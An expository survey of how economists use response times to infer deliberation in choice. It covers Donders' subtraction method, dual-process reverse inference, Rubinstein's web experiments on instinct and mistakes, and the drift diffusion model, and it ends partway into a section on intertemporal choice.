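# Response times as evidence of deliberation in economic choice

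## What a response time records and what can be inferred from it

Response time, also called decision time or latency, is the interval between the appearance of a choice problem and the recorded answer. Economists often record it in experiments on risk, saving, shopping and games, and many treat it as evidence of deliberation, which means gathering, weighing or computing information about the options before choosing. Response times are hard to interpret this way because people can be quick for very different reasons.

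A participant sees two lotteries on a screen. Lottery A pays $40 with probability 0.5, and Lottery B pays $90 with probability 0.2; otherwise each pays nothing. She picks A after three seconds. She may like good odds so much that she strongly preferred A. She may have found the problem easy, with only four numbers to take in. She may have noticed that the expected values ($20 and $18) are close, decided that more thought would not settle the matter, and given up. If this was her sixtieth pair of lotteries, practice may account for the speed. She may have used a heuristic, a rule that uses only part of the information or simpler operations, such as "take the higher probability", which ignores the prizes. Or she may have been disengaged and clicked the left-hand button to get to the end.

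Each of these explanations fits both the choice and the three-second response time, but they predict different things about what she would do next. Someone who follows the probability rule will still take A if B's prize rises to $500, while someone who is clicking on the left will take whichever option the experimenter puts there.

### What the clock covers

A response time usually runs from when the problem appears to when the participant submits an answer. *The process of choice in games*, by Coricelli, Polonio and Vostroknutov, describes this convention in a much-debated experiment on cooperation. In that interval the participant reads, perhaps deliberates, and moves a hand to press a key. *Parsing a Cognitive Task* (Sigman and Dehaene, 2005) models a number-comparison task as a similar sequence of perception, a decision based on noisy evidence, and a response. In a lottery choice the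 stages probably overlap, since someone reading the second prize is already comparing it with the first. *Fairness is intuitive* (Myrseth and Wollbrant, 2016), a commentary on an economics paper of the same name, points out that reading and understanding instructions itself takes some deliberation. A very quick decision may therefore rest on thinking the participant did while reading.

The hope of separating the stages goes back to the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders, who published *The speed of mental processes* in 1868. His plan, in a sentence that Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015) quote in *Donders is dead*, was to "interpose into the process of physiological time some new components of mental action" and measure the lengthening. The Donders Institute's *Biography F.C. Donders* explains the method with lamps and buttons. In task *a* a person sees one lamp and presses one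 button when it lights. Task *c* has two lamps but still one button, and the person must press for the target lamp only. In task *b* each lamp has its own button. Task *c* adds discrimination between lamps to task *a*, and task *b* adds a choice between responses to task *c*, so that

discrimination time = T(c) − T(a)

choice time = T(b) − T(c).

If the averages were 200 milliseconds for *a*, 240 for *c* and 290 for *b*, discrimination would take 40 milliseconds and choosing the response would take 50. Donders did find that people were quickest on the simple task and slowest on the choice task.

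The subtraction is sound only if the two tasks differ in one respect and the other stages stay the same. Economic choices rarely meet this condition. If a third prize is added to each lottery, the participant has more to read and multiply, but she may also stop multiplying and use a shortcut, so her total time could even fall. Weindel, van Maanen and Borst (2024), in *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series*, write that psychologists still treat response time as a sum of several processes. They hold that response times alone limit a researcher's ability to decide between competing hypotheses, and they add recordings of brain activity.

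Economists were slow to use response times, partly because neoclassical economics equates preference with choice. As Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) put it in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, that Alice prefers x to y means only that she picks x when offered both. On that view, her hesitation is of no interest. Mosteller and Nogee used response times in 1951, and Nathaniel Wilcox used them to study lottery choices in 1993, but wider use came after 2000. Ariel Rubinstein's large online collections of response times were among the early examples. Coricelli and colleagues attribute the change to models of bounded rationality, which describe the steps by which people with limited cognitive abilities reach a choice, and to neuroeconomics, which brought in psychologists' tools.

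Low cost also helped. Experimental software already put a time stamp on each answer, so economists could recover response times even from experiments not designed to study them. In *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a long survey of the field, Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017) write that collecting this extra variable costs virtually nothing. They add that participants do not notice the recording, so it does not affect their behaviour. Eye-trackers and requests to think aloud can affect it.

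### Skew, personal speed and slow connections

Response times are awkward to analyse because they cannot fall below zero but have no comparable upper limit, which gives their distribution a long right tail. If five people take 2, 3, 3, 4 and 28 seconds, the median is 3 seconds but the mean is 8, longer than four of the five took. Completion times for whole surveys are also skewed, but less so. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports total completion times for 2,159 participants, with a median of 862 seconds, a mean of 983 and a maximum of 3,853.

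For this reason Spiliopoulos and Ortmann warn against analyses built on raw means, and discuss medians and logarithms instead. Medians are biased in small samples, so a researcher should not use them to compare conditions with different numbers of observations. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so a rise from 2 to 4 seconds counts as much as a rise from 20 to 40. This reduces the influence of the 28-second answer, and the average of the five logarithms, converted back into seconds, is about 4.6.

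With either device, researchers still have to decide what to do with extreme times. A very short time may be a guess, and a very long one may come from someone who was bored and looking away. Dropping such answers is a judgment that can be wrong. In the moral-judgment survey, 108 people finished faster than the 5% cutoff of 407 seconds, but 52 of them had still written at least one explanation or comment.

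People also differ in how fast they do almost anything at a keyboard. If Ann usually answers in two seconds and Ben in five, the difference in time between a risky choice by Ann and a safe one by Ben mostly reflects their usual speeds. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann judge that how much a person deliberates is also a fairly stable trait. Researchers can account for these differences by comparing each participant's times with that participant's own average, or by measuring personal speed separately. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues, in the paper that Myrseth and Wollbrant criticise, did the latter by timing participants on three routine demographic questions and using the result as a control for "swiftness".

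Equipment also adds error. In their survey, Spiliopoulos and Ortmann report a test in which light sensors gave times about half a second shorter than those from z-Tree, the most popular software for economics experiments. Online, each participant's computer and connection add further delays. Economists mostly work with times of several seconds and compare one treatment with another, so a constant delay cancels when they subtract the averages, and random delays tend to average out in large samples. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann show little concern about these errors, perhaps slightly too little for quick choices. A constant delay does not cancel when times are converted to logarithms. For example, adding half a second to times of 2 and 4 seconds reduces the ratio between them from 2 to 1.8.

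### From "intuitive processes are fast" to "this choice was intuitive"

Economists have mostly interpreted response times through dual-process theory, the view that judgment draws on a fast, automatic process and a slow, effortful one. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann catalogued 52 studies of response times in games, 48% of which relied on such a model. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* gives the usual description, in which intuitive processes are fast, automatic, effortless and emotional, whereas deliberative ones are controlled and reflective, use working memory, and let a person think through hypothetical cases.

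Some criticisms of the theory bear directly on timing. According to Coricelli and colleagues' summary, Keren and Schul objected in 2009 that researchers rely on their own intuition to decide what each system does in a given task. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, disputes the assumption that the two processes produce different answers. He reviews the evidence on reasoning, moral judgment and prosocial behaviour and finds no good reason to think that intuition cannot produce certain types of response. If he is right, researchers can seldom infer the process from the answer, since a correct or carefully balanced choice may also be intuitive. They would then have to rely more on response times, and it is not clear that response times can identify the process.

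The forward claim, that intuitive processes are fast, can at least be tested. Researchers can construct problems that, according to the theory, intuition should be enough to solve, and check whether people answer them faster. The editorial *Personality and Cognition in Economic Decision Making* summarises work in which Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues did this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. As the theory predicts, participants answered faster when the researchers had rewritten a puzzle so that intuition and calculation led to the same answer. The evidence was mixed for questions about decision biases, where people took longer overall.

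Reverse inference takes a fast choice as evidence that the process behind it was intuitive. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) distinguish this from the claim that intuitive processes are fast. They recall that psychologists in the 1990s used response times to decide whether people search a scene item by item or all at once, until several researchers showed that response times depended heavily on how easily the viewer could tell the items apart. A similar problem can arise with choices between lotteries. In the drift diffusion model, where noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary and triggers a choice, a single process produces quick choices whenever one option is much better than the other.

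"Fast" is also relative. Cappelen and colleagues found that people who divided money fairly took 38.4 seconds on average, while people who divided it selfishly took 48.5, and concluded that fairness was intuitive. Myrseth and Wollbrant reply that more than thirty seconds is ample time to reflect, so both groups may have deliberated, the selfish group for longer.

Bayes' rule puts a number on what a fast choice is worth as evidence. Write I for an intuitive choice, D for a deliberate one and F for a fast one. Then

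P(I | F) = P(F | I) P(I) / [P(F | I) P(I) + P(F | D) P(D)].

Suppose that 80% of intuitive choices and 30% of deliberate ones are fast, and that 20% of all choices are intuitive. Out of 100 choices, 20 are intuitive, of which 16 are fast, and 80 are deliberate, of which 24 are fast. A fast choice is then intuitive with probability 16/40, or 0.40, so it is more likely deliberate, even though intuitive choices are fast more often. If half of all choices are intuitive and the rates stay the same, 40 intuitive and 15 deliberate choices are fast, and the probability rises to 40/55, or 0.73. With these rates, a fast choice is more likely intuitive than deliberate only if intuitive choices make up more than about 27% of the total.

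That share is usually unknown, and it is often what the researcher wants to find out. The 30% also varies, because people deliberate faster on easier problems. If 60% of deliberate choices are fast, the probability that a fast choice is intuitive falls from 0.73 to 0.57. If 80% are fast, the probability stays at one half, so a fast choice carries no information. Disengaged participants also lower the probability. If 45 of 100 choices are intuitive, 45 are deliberate and 10 are fast clicks by disengaged participants, then with the original 80% and 30%, the probability that a fast choice is intuitive is about 0.61.

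In *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*, D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues (2026) timed 652 participants as they divided money among four people, and also gave them a reflection test. They call response time an imperfect proxy for processing of the particular decision, because conflict, difficulty, strength of preference and information search all affect it. The relationship between response time and generosity depended on a participant's tendency to take other people's perspective, but they found no comparable pattern for the test scores. This suggests that how long someone takes over one decision is different from how reflective they are in general.

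### Observed times and imposed limits

In all these cases the participants took as long as they liked. An experimenter can instead impose the time with a deadline or a minimum wait. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann call observed times endogenous and imposed ones exogenous. About half of the studies in their catalogue imposed no limit.

An observed response time is an outcome, like the choice itself, and the two can share a cause. A person who strongly prefers lottery A will pick it quickly, so a correlation between speed and choosing A does not show that hurrying makes people choose A. Observed times are more useful for distinguishing between theories of how people decide when those theories predict the same choices. For example, someone who multiplies prizes by probabilities should slow down when the experimenter replaces $40 and 0.5 with $41.70 and 0.48, while someone who just looks for the higher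 probability should barely slow down.

Even when an experiment sets no explicit time limit, participants are not entirely free to take as long as they like. Recruitment notices mention how long the session will last, and participants may have to wait for the slowest person in the room before they can be paid and leave. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann suspect that such unspoken limits, which vary between laboratories, explain some of the contradictory results in the literature. They suggest letting people who finish early surf the internet.

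Randomly assigned deadlines can show how having less time affects what people choose, but not whether the hurried choices are intuitive. Under time pressure, people take in less information, take it in faster, and shift towards comparing the options on a few attributes. A deadline can therefore replace one way of deciding with another that may still be deliberate. Deadlines can also be too long to rule out deliberation. In David Rand and colleagues' time-pressure experiments on cooperation, Myrseth and Wollbrant note, median response times were 6 to 13 seconds, at least twice as long as the lottery chooser needed.

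Under a deadline, some participants make mistakes because they have not understood the task. In a game where the players know that everyone is in a hurry, they may also change their beliefs about what the others will do, and the researcher cannot then tell a change in preferences from a change in expectations. Choices between lotteries avoid this second problem. Other participants miss the deadline. Critics of the first of Rand's studies objected that the analysis had excluded half of the participants for this reason. If half of a group misses the deadline and 60% of the rest choose the risky lottery, the share of the full group that would choose it could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

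Minimum waits are no easier to interpret. Grimm and Mengel had people spend about ten minutes on a questionnaire before responding to an offer in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division of money and both get nothing if the other rejects it. More of them accepted than in the standard game. They may have thought the offer over, or their annoyance may have worn off.

Experimenters can learn more from timing by asking for a provisional choice and letting participants revise it over time. This records what each person would have chosen at several moments instead of one. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann also recommend applying each time limit to both easy and hard problems. If a limit changes choices only on the hard problems, participants probably ran out of time to work them out, and a general shift to intuition is a less likely explanation.

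## Rubinstein's studies of instinct, mistakes and simple rules

Ariel Rubinstein, an economic theorist at Tel Aviv University and New York University, has studied response times using a website he built with Eli Zvuluny. Teachers of game theory use the site to set their students short problems, some of them games and others choices between lotteries. The students answer anonymously and without pay. In *Response time and decision making*, Rubinstein (2013) reports more than 45,000 participants from 717 classes in 46 countries. The server in Tel Aviv recorded the time between sending each problem and receiving the answer. The times vary so much that Rubinstein thinks a researcher needs hundreds of people per question to get a clear result.

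Rubinstein's main tool is a graph of F_x(t), the share of the people choosing answer x who had replied within t seconds. He plots one curve for each answer to a problem. If F_x(t) > F_y(t) at every t, a larger share of the x group than of the y group has replied at every moment. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance, and Rubinstein regards it as the clearest evidence such data can give that y takes longer to choose than x.

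### Instinctive and reasoned moves

Rubinstein sorted moves in games into three kinds in *Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning* (2007). Cognitive moves come from reasoning, instinctive moves from a gut response, and reasonless moves from something close to picking at random. He classified the moves by intuition and expected cognitive ones to take longer than instinctive ones.

In one of Rubinstein's games, the instinctive choice seems easy to tell from the deliberate one. You choose T or B while an opponent chooses L or R. T pays you 2 if the opponent plays L, B pays you 1 if the opponent plays R, and the other two combinations pay nothing. Whatever you win, the opponent loses. In equilibrium you play T with a probability p that leaves the opponent indifferent between L and R, so 2p = 1 − p and p = 1/3. Yet 63% of 2,029 students chose T. Their median time was 37 seconds, against 50 for those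 who chose B. Rubinstein suggests that the payoff of 2 draws players to T, and that they choose B only after thinking about the opponent, who has good reason to avoid L. When he later put students in the opponent's position, 85% played R. Against them, B pays 0.85 on average and T only 0.30.

In the ultimatum game, Rubinstein had no such independent basis for labelling choices as instinctive. Of 3,202 people about to attend one of his lectures on the game theorist John Nash, 47% offered half of an imaginary $100, with a median time of 43 seconds. The median times for lower offers ranged from 52 to 56 seconds. Rubinstein concedes that either the equal split or the greedy offer might be the instinctive one, and he classifies the equal split as instinctive because it was faster. This is reverse inference, and another explanation is possible. Half is a safe offer, while a proposer who considers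 offering $30 has to guess whether the other player will accept it. *Being of two minds* gives this explanation some support. In this 2008 experiment, proposers under time pressure offered more, apparently for strategic reasons and not out of concern for the other player.

The response times of players who received offers fit the theory less well. Rubinstein asked people whether they would accept $10 out of the $100, and about 63% said yes. The median response time was 27 seconds for both acceptances and refusals in the lecture audiences, and 20 seconds for both among students. A brain-imaging study by Sanfey and colleagues had tied acceptance to cognition and refusal to emotion, which suggests that refusals should be faster. Rubinstein takes the identical times as a reason to doubt the brain-imaging result, but they could equally be a reason to doubt that response times always separate emotion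 from calculation.

Response times also cannot separate instinctive choices from arbitrary ones. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name an amount between $180 and $300. Both receive the lower amount, and $5 then passes from the player who named more to the player who named less. In the lecture audiences, people who named $300 took a median of 72 seconds, and those who named an amount from $181 to $294 took 70. Rubinstein plausibly calls $300 instinctive and the lower amounts arbitrary, but he bases this distinction on the amounts themselves rather than the response times. People who named $295 to $299 took longer, at 96 seconds. A player reaches those amounts by expecting the other to name $300 and undercutting it.

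Rubinstein (2016), in *A Typology of Players*, classified people by how often they chose actions associated with slow responses. In each of ten games, he labelled an action contemplative if the median response time of those who chose it was longer than the median for all players, and instinctive if it was shorter. A person's contemplative index is the share of games in which he chose a contemplative action. Because the index is based on choices rather than the person's own response times, someone who reasons quickly can score high, and someone who hesitates before following a gut feeling can score low. To check the labels, Rubinstein showed 17 economics graduate students the two groups of actions in each game, without the times, and asked which group was more instinctive. A clear majority picked the faster group in seven games, and the students split about evenly in the other three.

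The index predicts behaviour only weakly. For each game, Rubinstein calculated a person's index from their other games and compared it with their choice in that one. The rank correlation was between 0.05 and 0.15 in eight games and about 0.01 in the other two. A single choice is noisy, so large correlations were unlikely, but these are still small. The index did best on the $10 ultimatum offer, where response times had shown no pattern. Among people with an index of 0.4 or less, 49% said they would accept the offer, compared with 68% of those above 0.4.

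A contemplative action can be a poor one. In the traveller's dilemma, the equilibrium choice of $180 counts as contemplative, but it can never earn more than $185, and most other players name far more than that.

### Four problems with a right answer

Whether slow answers are better is easier to check when a problem has a correct solution. In the 2013 paper Rubinstein used a pair of roulette games that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had devised in 1986:

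| | White | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 90%: $0 | 6%: $45 | 1%: $30 | 3%: −$15 |
| Game B | 90%: $0 | 7%: $45 | 1%: −$10 | 2%: −$15 |

B is the better game. It replaces A's 1% chance of winning $30 with another 1% chance of winning $45, replaces one of A's three 1% chances of losing $15 with a 1% chance of losing only $10, and is otherwise the same. But white is identical in both games and red and yellow are nearly identical, so a player who cancels those colours and compares only green will choose A, which is $40 better on green. The 2,785 participants split evenly between the two games. Among the quarter who answered fastest, 70% chose A, compared with 25% of the slowest quarter.

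Three other problems gave the same pattern. In "count the Fs", participants counted the Fs in a short text that contains six, three of them in the word "of", which readers tend to skip. In the sequence problem, a die has four green faces and two red ones, and participants bet on a run of colours appearing somewhere in 20 rolls. Most people bet on GRGRRR, which contains the correct answer, RGRRR, and so cannot appear without it. In the psychologist Peter Wason's card problem, four cards show 4, U, 3 and M, and participants say which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is U and 3, since only those cards could have a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other. The median times below come from a longer draft, Rubinstein (2012), in *Response Time and Decision Making*.

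| Problem | Median time, correct answer | Median time, most common mistake | Correct, fastest quarter | Correct, slowest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two roulettes | 93 s | 54 s | 30% | 75% |
| Count the Fs | 59 s | 48 s | 29% | 46% |
| Likely sequence | 78 s | 62 s | 26% | 47% |
| Wason cards | 124 s | 92 s | 6% | 14% |

Mistakes were faster than correct answers in all four problems, but taking a long time did not guarantee a correct answer. The slowest quarter of respondents on the Wason cards spent a median of about four minutes, and 86% of them got it wrong.

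Here too the choice and the time may share a cause. Someone who notices the $40 difference on green has an apparently good reason to choose A, and stops deliberating. Part of the pattern seems to come from how quickly people usually answer. Rubinstein ranked everyone who had answered at least nine problems by general speed. Among the fastest quarter, 61% chose A, compared with 36% of the slowest quarter. This gap is smaller than the one between 70% and 25%, but still large.

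Whether a response time is fast depends on the problem. Rubinstein also presented the same two roulettes with their matching chances listed side by side, which makes it easy to see which is better. According to the 2012 draft, 93% chose correctly in this version, with a median time of 32 seconds, well below the 54 seconds taken by people who got the original version wrong. The few who still chose the worse roulette took 16 seconds.

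### Inconsistent choices that were not faster

Rubinstein then turned to choices that conflict with standard theory, where economists disagree about whether anyone has made a mistake. The best known is the Allais paradox, which he gave in Kahneman and Tversky's version:

- Lottery A pays $4,000 with probability 0.2. Lottery B pays $3,000 with probability 0.25.
- Lottery C pays $4,000 with probability 0.8. Lottery D pays $3,000 for certain.

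The independence axiom of expected utility theory requires that if you prefer one lottery to another, you still prefer it when both are mixed with the same chance of the same third outcome. Lottery C pays $4,000 with probability 0.8, and D pays $3,000 for certain. Lottery A gives a one-in-four chance of playing C, B gives a one-in-four chance of getting D, and both otherwise pay nothing. Someone who prefers D to C should therefore prefer B to A. With the utility of $0 set at zero, choosing A means that 0.2u(4000) > 0.25u(3000). Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8u(4000) > u(3000), the condition for choosing C.

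Of the 5,528 people who answered both questions, 49% broke the axiom, mostly by choosing A and D. Rubinstein compared those who were faster than the median on both questions with those who were slower on both. The two groups were about equally consistent (52% of the fast group and 53% of the slow group), but they favored different consistent pairs. In the fast group, 40% chose the two safer lotteries, B and D, and 12% chose A and C, which have the higher expected payoffs. In the slow group, 20% chose B and D and 33% chose A and C.

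The fast and slow groups were consistent at nearly the same rate, 52% and 53%, but the rate expected by chance differs between them because it depends on how popular each lottery is in the group. If the two answers were unrelated, about 47% of the fast group and 44% of the slow group would still have been consistent. The slow group therefore beat chance by nine or ten points and the fast group by about five. The difference is small, but it makes the claim that "time adds nothing" a little too strong.

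Two more problems gave similar results. The Ellsberg paradox tests whether people bet consistently on an urn whose mixture of colours they only partly know. Among fast responders, 47% were consistent, compared with 44% of slow responders. In Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, which describes the same two programmes first by deaths and then by lives saved, 66% of fast responders and 68% of slow responders were consistent.

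Rubinstein argues that these inconsistencies are probably not mistakes, because mistakes are fast and the inconsistencies are not. His conclusion may be right, but the argument works only if mistakes are generally fast, and in one task in the same paper they were not.

### The holiday questionnaire

Rubinstein asked 729 people, most of them master's or doctoral students of economics, to compare nine holiday packages two at a time, in 36 questions. Each package had a destination (Paris or Rome), a price, a hotel rating and a food rating. For each pair, participants could prefer either package or declare indifference. He then counted cycles, which are sets of three packages on which a participant's answers were intransitive, for example preferring x to y and y to z but not x to z.

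Only 12% of the students had no cycles in their preferences. The median number of cycles was 7 and the maximum was 58. Two of the packages described the same weekend in Paris with the details in a different order, and 91% of the students said they were indifferent between them. The most common cycles nevertheless involved this pair. A student would call the two packages equal, prefer one of them to a third package, and then not prefer the other to that third package.

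This time faster students tended to make fewer errors. Of the fastest quarter, 38% had three cycles or fewer, compared with 24% of the slowest quarter. Rubinstein explains this by suggesting that many consistent students were applying a simple rule. Of the 84 students with no cycles, 48 put a single attribute first: the destination for 29 of them, the price for 12, the hotel for 4 and the food for 3. Another 4 were indifferent throughout. Always taking the cheaper package is quick, and it cannot produce a cycle among packages with different prices, because prices are ordered. Rubinstein contrasts this with a student who prefers Paris to Rome but looks for good food in Paris and a good hotel in Rome. That rule is also transitive, but anyone applying it 36 times has many chances to make a mistake.

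Such a student may end up with several cycles and still have considered more of what matters to her than the one who looked only at prices. Economists sometimes judge how well people decide by how consistent their choices are, and Rubinstein contrasts his result with a 2011 paper by Choi and colleagues that does this. Rubinstein's data do not show which students would have enjoyed their holidays more.

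In both the roulette problem and the holiday questionnaire, people probably saved time by leaving out part of the information. In the roulette problem, they left out information that mattered and made an error. But people who ignored food in the holiday questionnaire could still make transitive choices. A researcher who knows only that an answer was fast cannot tell which of these happened.

The fastest quarter of students probably included both careless students and students following a simple rule. According to the 2012 draft, most of this quarter seem to have paid too little attention and had many cycles. Among the slower three quarters, students who took longer tended to have more cycles. The long series of similar questions may also have encouraged people to adopt a rule. Rubinstein suggests that such experiments should count each person as one observation, however many questions that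 person answers.

### Pay, pizza and who took part

Many experimental economists distrust answers given without financial incentives. Rubinstein replies that people have good imaginations, and that asking them to imagine a situation focuses them at least as well as a few dollars would. He points out that only 3% of participants in "count the Fs" gave a number outside the range from 3 to 6, so few can have answered at random. He accepts that pay may be necessary to keep people awake during very boring tasks. He found signs of inattention in the holiday questionnaire, which he described as "rather tedious".

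Brañas-Garza, Leon-Mejia and Miller (2007), in *Response Time under Monetary Incentives*, ran the ultimatum game in a laboratory for real money. Response time correlated significantly with responders' behaviour but not with offers. They describe this as a reversal of Rubinstein's findings and attribute it to the money. But Rubinstein collected his data through a website, which differs from a laboratory in more than pay. A correlation is also a poor test of his claim about offers, because people who offered exactly half were faster than those who offered less or more, and a straight line can miss much of that pattern. Brañas-Garza, Meloso and Miller (2013), in *Interactive and Moral Reasoning*, had 192 paid students play the ultimatum game, so only 96 made offers, a much smaller sample than Rubinstein's thousands. Longer times went with rarer and more varied choices, which fits a fast and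 popular equal split fairly well.

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) offered students in Nairobi no incentive, ordinary laboratory pay, or stakes worth more than a month's income. The tasks included the Wason cards. Very high stakes raised response times by 40% but improved performance only slightly or not at all. Rubinstein's unpaid participants may therefore have answered faster than paid ones would have, but lack of pay is unlikely to explain most of their mistakes.

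The second complaint is that participants could take a phone call, browse the web or eat pizza while the clock ran, as a referee of another paper based on the website objected. Rubinstein answers that nobody knows what a person in a laboratory is thinking about either, and that he only compares the times of people who gave different answers. Unless eating pizza changes the choice, it should lengthen the times for all answers alike. This is a good reply for interruptions and slow connections, which if anything blur the comparison by putting distracted people into the slowest quarter alongside the careful ones. It works less well for lack of interest, which can affect both the choice and the time. If bored students click on whatever looks good first, some of the quick mistakes reflect boredom more than instinct.

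Self-selection is a harder objection to answer. The participants were mostly students of game theory whose teachers had chosen to use the site, and some already knew the problems. In the traveller's dilemma, 20% of students named the equilibrium amount of $180, compared with 13% of the lecture audiences, and Rubinstein suspects that some of the students were remembering a course. An answer remembered from a course can be fast without being instinctive. However, the website reached a more varied population than most laboratories do, and his participants chose much as those in earlier experiments had. The order of the main answers to the traveller's dilemma by speed was also similar for the students and the lecture audiences, although the students were slower overall.

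Participants also selected themselves into the fast and slow groups, and a larger sample cannot fix that. Rubinstein mostly declines to report statistical tests because he considers his differences too large to need them. In 2007 he gave in to readers and ran some, and most of the p-values were far below 0.001. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gaps. But students may take a long time over the roulettes because they read English slowly, are anxious about being wrong or enjoy puzzles, and only in the last two cases is there reason to expect the extra time to improve their choices.

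## Quick choices from strong preferences

Rubinstein mostly traced quick answers to instinct, simple rules or carelessness. People also choose quickly when they like one option much better than the other. Someone who loves coffee and strongly dislikes tea will pick coffee almost at once, while someone who enjoys both may hesitate. In the drift diffusion model, the first person chooses sooner because she gathers evidence about her preference faster.

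### How the model works

Psychologists first applied the model to perceptual tasks, such as judging whether a screen shows more white pixels or more black ones. Economists now use it for choices between snacks, lotteries and payments. The person in the model keeps a running total of evidence, x. A positive total favours option A and a negative one favours option B. In each short interval dt, the total changes by

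dx = v dt + σ dW.

The drift v is the average evidence she gains per unit of time. In economic applications it is usually proportional to the difference in value between the options, so v = k(u(A) − u(B)), where k is the rate at which she turns a difference in value into evidence. The other term is random noise with mean zero and strength σ. It might arise, for example, because her attention shifts between a snack's taste and its price.

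She stops when the total reaches one of two boundaries, taking A at +a and B at −a. The starting point is the total before she has considered anything, and is zero if she does not lean either way. Her response time also includes non-decision time, which *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* divides into the time to take in the problem and the time to make the response.

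Suppose that σ = 1, time is measured in seconds, and A is the better option for her, with a drift of 0.5. In a tenth of a second, the drift adds 0.05 to the total, while the noise typically moves it by about 0.32 in either direction. About 44% of these steps therefore go towards the worse option, compared with about 26% when the drift is 2. Over many steps, the drift adds up and the noise tends to cancel, so waiting for more evidence makes a mistake less likely.

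Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, set out exact formulas for the results of this process. If she starts at zero,

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/σ²)

probability of choosing the better option = 1/(1 + exp(−2av/σ²)).

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. As the drift approaches zero, the mean decision time approaches a²/σ², so even someone with no preference eventually reaches a boundary through noise alone.

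| Boundary a | Drift v | Mean decision time | Probability of choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | near 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Raising the drift from 0.5 to 2 roughly halves the mean decision time. Lowering the boundary to 0.71 has about the same effect, with no change in preference. A researcher who saw only the average of 0.48 could not tell whether the person had a strong preference or was less cautious. The choices would help, since a person with the strong preference picks the better option 98% of the time, while the less cautious person picks it only 67% of the time.

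Choices alone are ambiguous in a different way. Echenique and colleagues point out that without response times the model reduces to the logit model, the standard statistical model of choice between discrete options. The probability of choosing the better option depends only on av/σ², so doubling the drift v and halving the boundary a leaves it unchanged. If the drift rises from 0.5 to 1 and the boundary falls from 1 to 0.5, a person still picks the better option 73% of the time, but her average response time falls from 0.92 seconds to 0.23.

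### Less caution and a head start

People lower their boundaries when time is expensive. In *Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time* (Hausfeld and Resnjanskij, 2018), 112 students in Konstanz chose between lotteries 180 times. In each round they had €3 in a "time account", which lost nothing, 10 cents, 30 cents or 100 cents per second, depending on the session. The average response time was 3.05 seconds when time was free and 1.30 seconds at the highest cost. Higher costs did not consistently change the students' estimated risk aversion, but they led the students to make more choices that went against their own estimated preferences.

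In Hausfeld and Resnjanskij's fit of the drift diffusion model, the distance between the boundaries fell from 2.73 to 1.34 at the highest cost. The formulas above reproduce the average response times well. A boundary of 1.37 (half of 2.73) and the fitted drift of 0.35 give a mean decision time of 1.73 seconds. Adding the fitted non-decision time of 1.25 seconds gives 2.98, close to the observed 3.05. At the highest cost, the same calculation gives 1.31 seconds, against an observed 1.30. The probability of choosing the better lottery falls from 72% to 63%. Each cost applied to a single session of 28 students, so some of the difference could come from who attended, but the drop in response time is large.

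A low boundary can also change what people appear to value. Someone who would rather keep a sum of money than give it away, with a drift of 0.5 towards keeping it, gives it away by mistake 27% of the time with a boundary of 1 and 33% of the time with a boundary of 0.71. The lower boundary makes her look more generous although her preferences are the same. Witzig (2024), in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, credits Hutcherson and colleagues with arguing that differences in boundaries can produce differences in altruistic choices. In Witzig's own experiment, added difficulty had a similar effect, as participants chose to give money away more often when they had to add up the amounts first. The extra arithmetic shifted their answers in the same direction when they only had to say which of two numbers was larger.

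Starting-point bias is a head start towards one option. Someone who usually takes the safe lottery may begin closer to that boundary before she sees the prizes. Suppose she has no preference between two lotteries (a drift of zero) but starts halfway from the midpoint to the safe boundary. The formulas in Srivastava and colleagues' paper imply that she takes the safe lottery 75% of the time. Someone with a drift of 0.5 towards the safe lottery and no bias takes it 73% of the time, so their choices are nearly indistinguishable.

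Their response times differ. With a = σ = 1, the biased person takes 0.58 on average when she picks the safe lottery and 1.25 when she picks the risky one, because she starts further from the risky boundary. The unbiased person averages 0.92 for both. This equality is a general property of the simple model. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) shows that with constant boundaries and a fixed drift, quick choices are exactly as likely to be right as slow ones.

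A head start towards one option can even outweigh a preference for the other. If the drift is 0.5 towards the risky lottery but she starts halfway to the safe boundary, she chooses the safe lottery 54% of the time. Her safe choices take 0.53 on average, and her risky choices take 1.17. Someone who inferred her preference from speed would wrongly conclude that she prefers the safe lottery.

### Money now or money later

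In *The Allocation of Time in Decision-Making*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) tested whether people choose faster when the options differ more in value. Across three studies, they asked 712 participants 27 questions such as "Would you prefer $54 today, or $55 in 117 days?" The rewards ranged from $11 to $85 and the delays from 7 to 186 days. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of being paid according to one of their choices.

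Chabris and colleagues measured the difference in value by estimating from people's choices how steeply they discount delayed money. They assumed that a reward Y after τ days is worth Y/(1 + ατ) today, where a higher α means less patience. In their Cognition study α was about 0.006. At that rate $75 in 61 days is worth about $54.90 today, so a choice between it and $55 now should be slow. The $55 in 117 days from the question above is worth only about $32 today, well below $54, so that choice should be quick.

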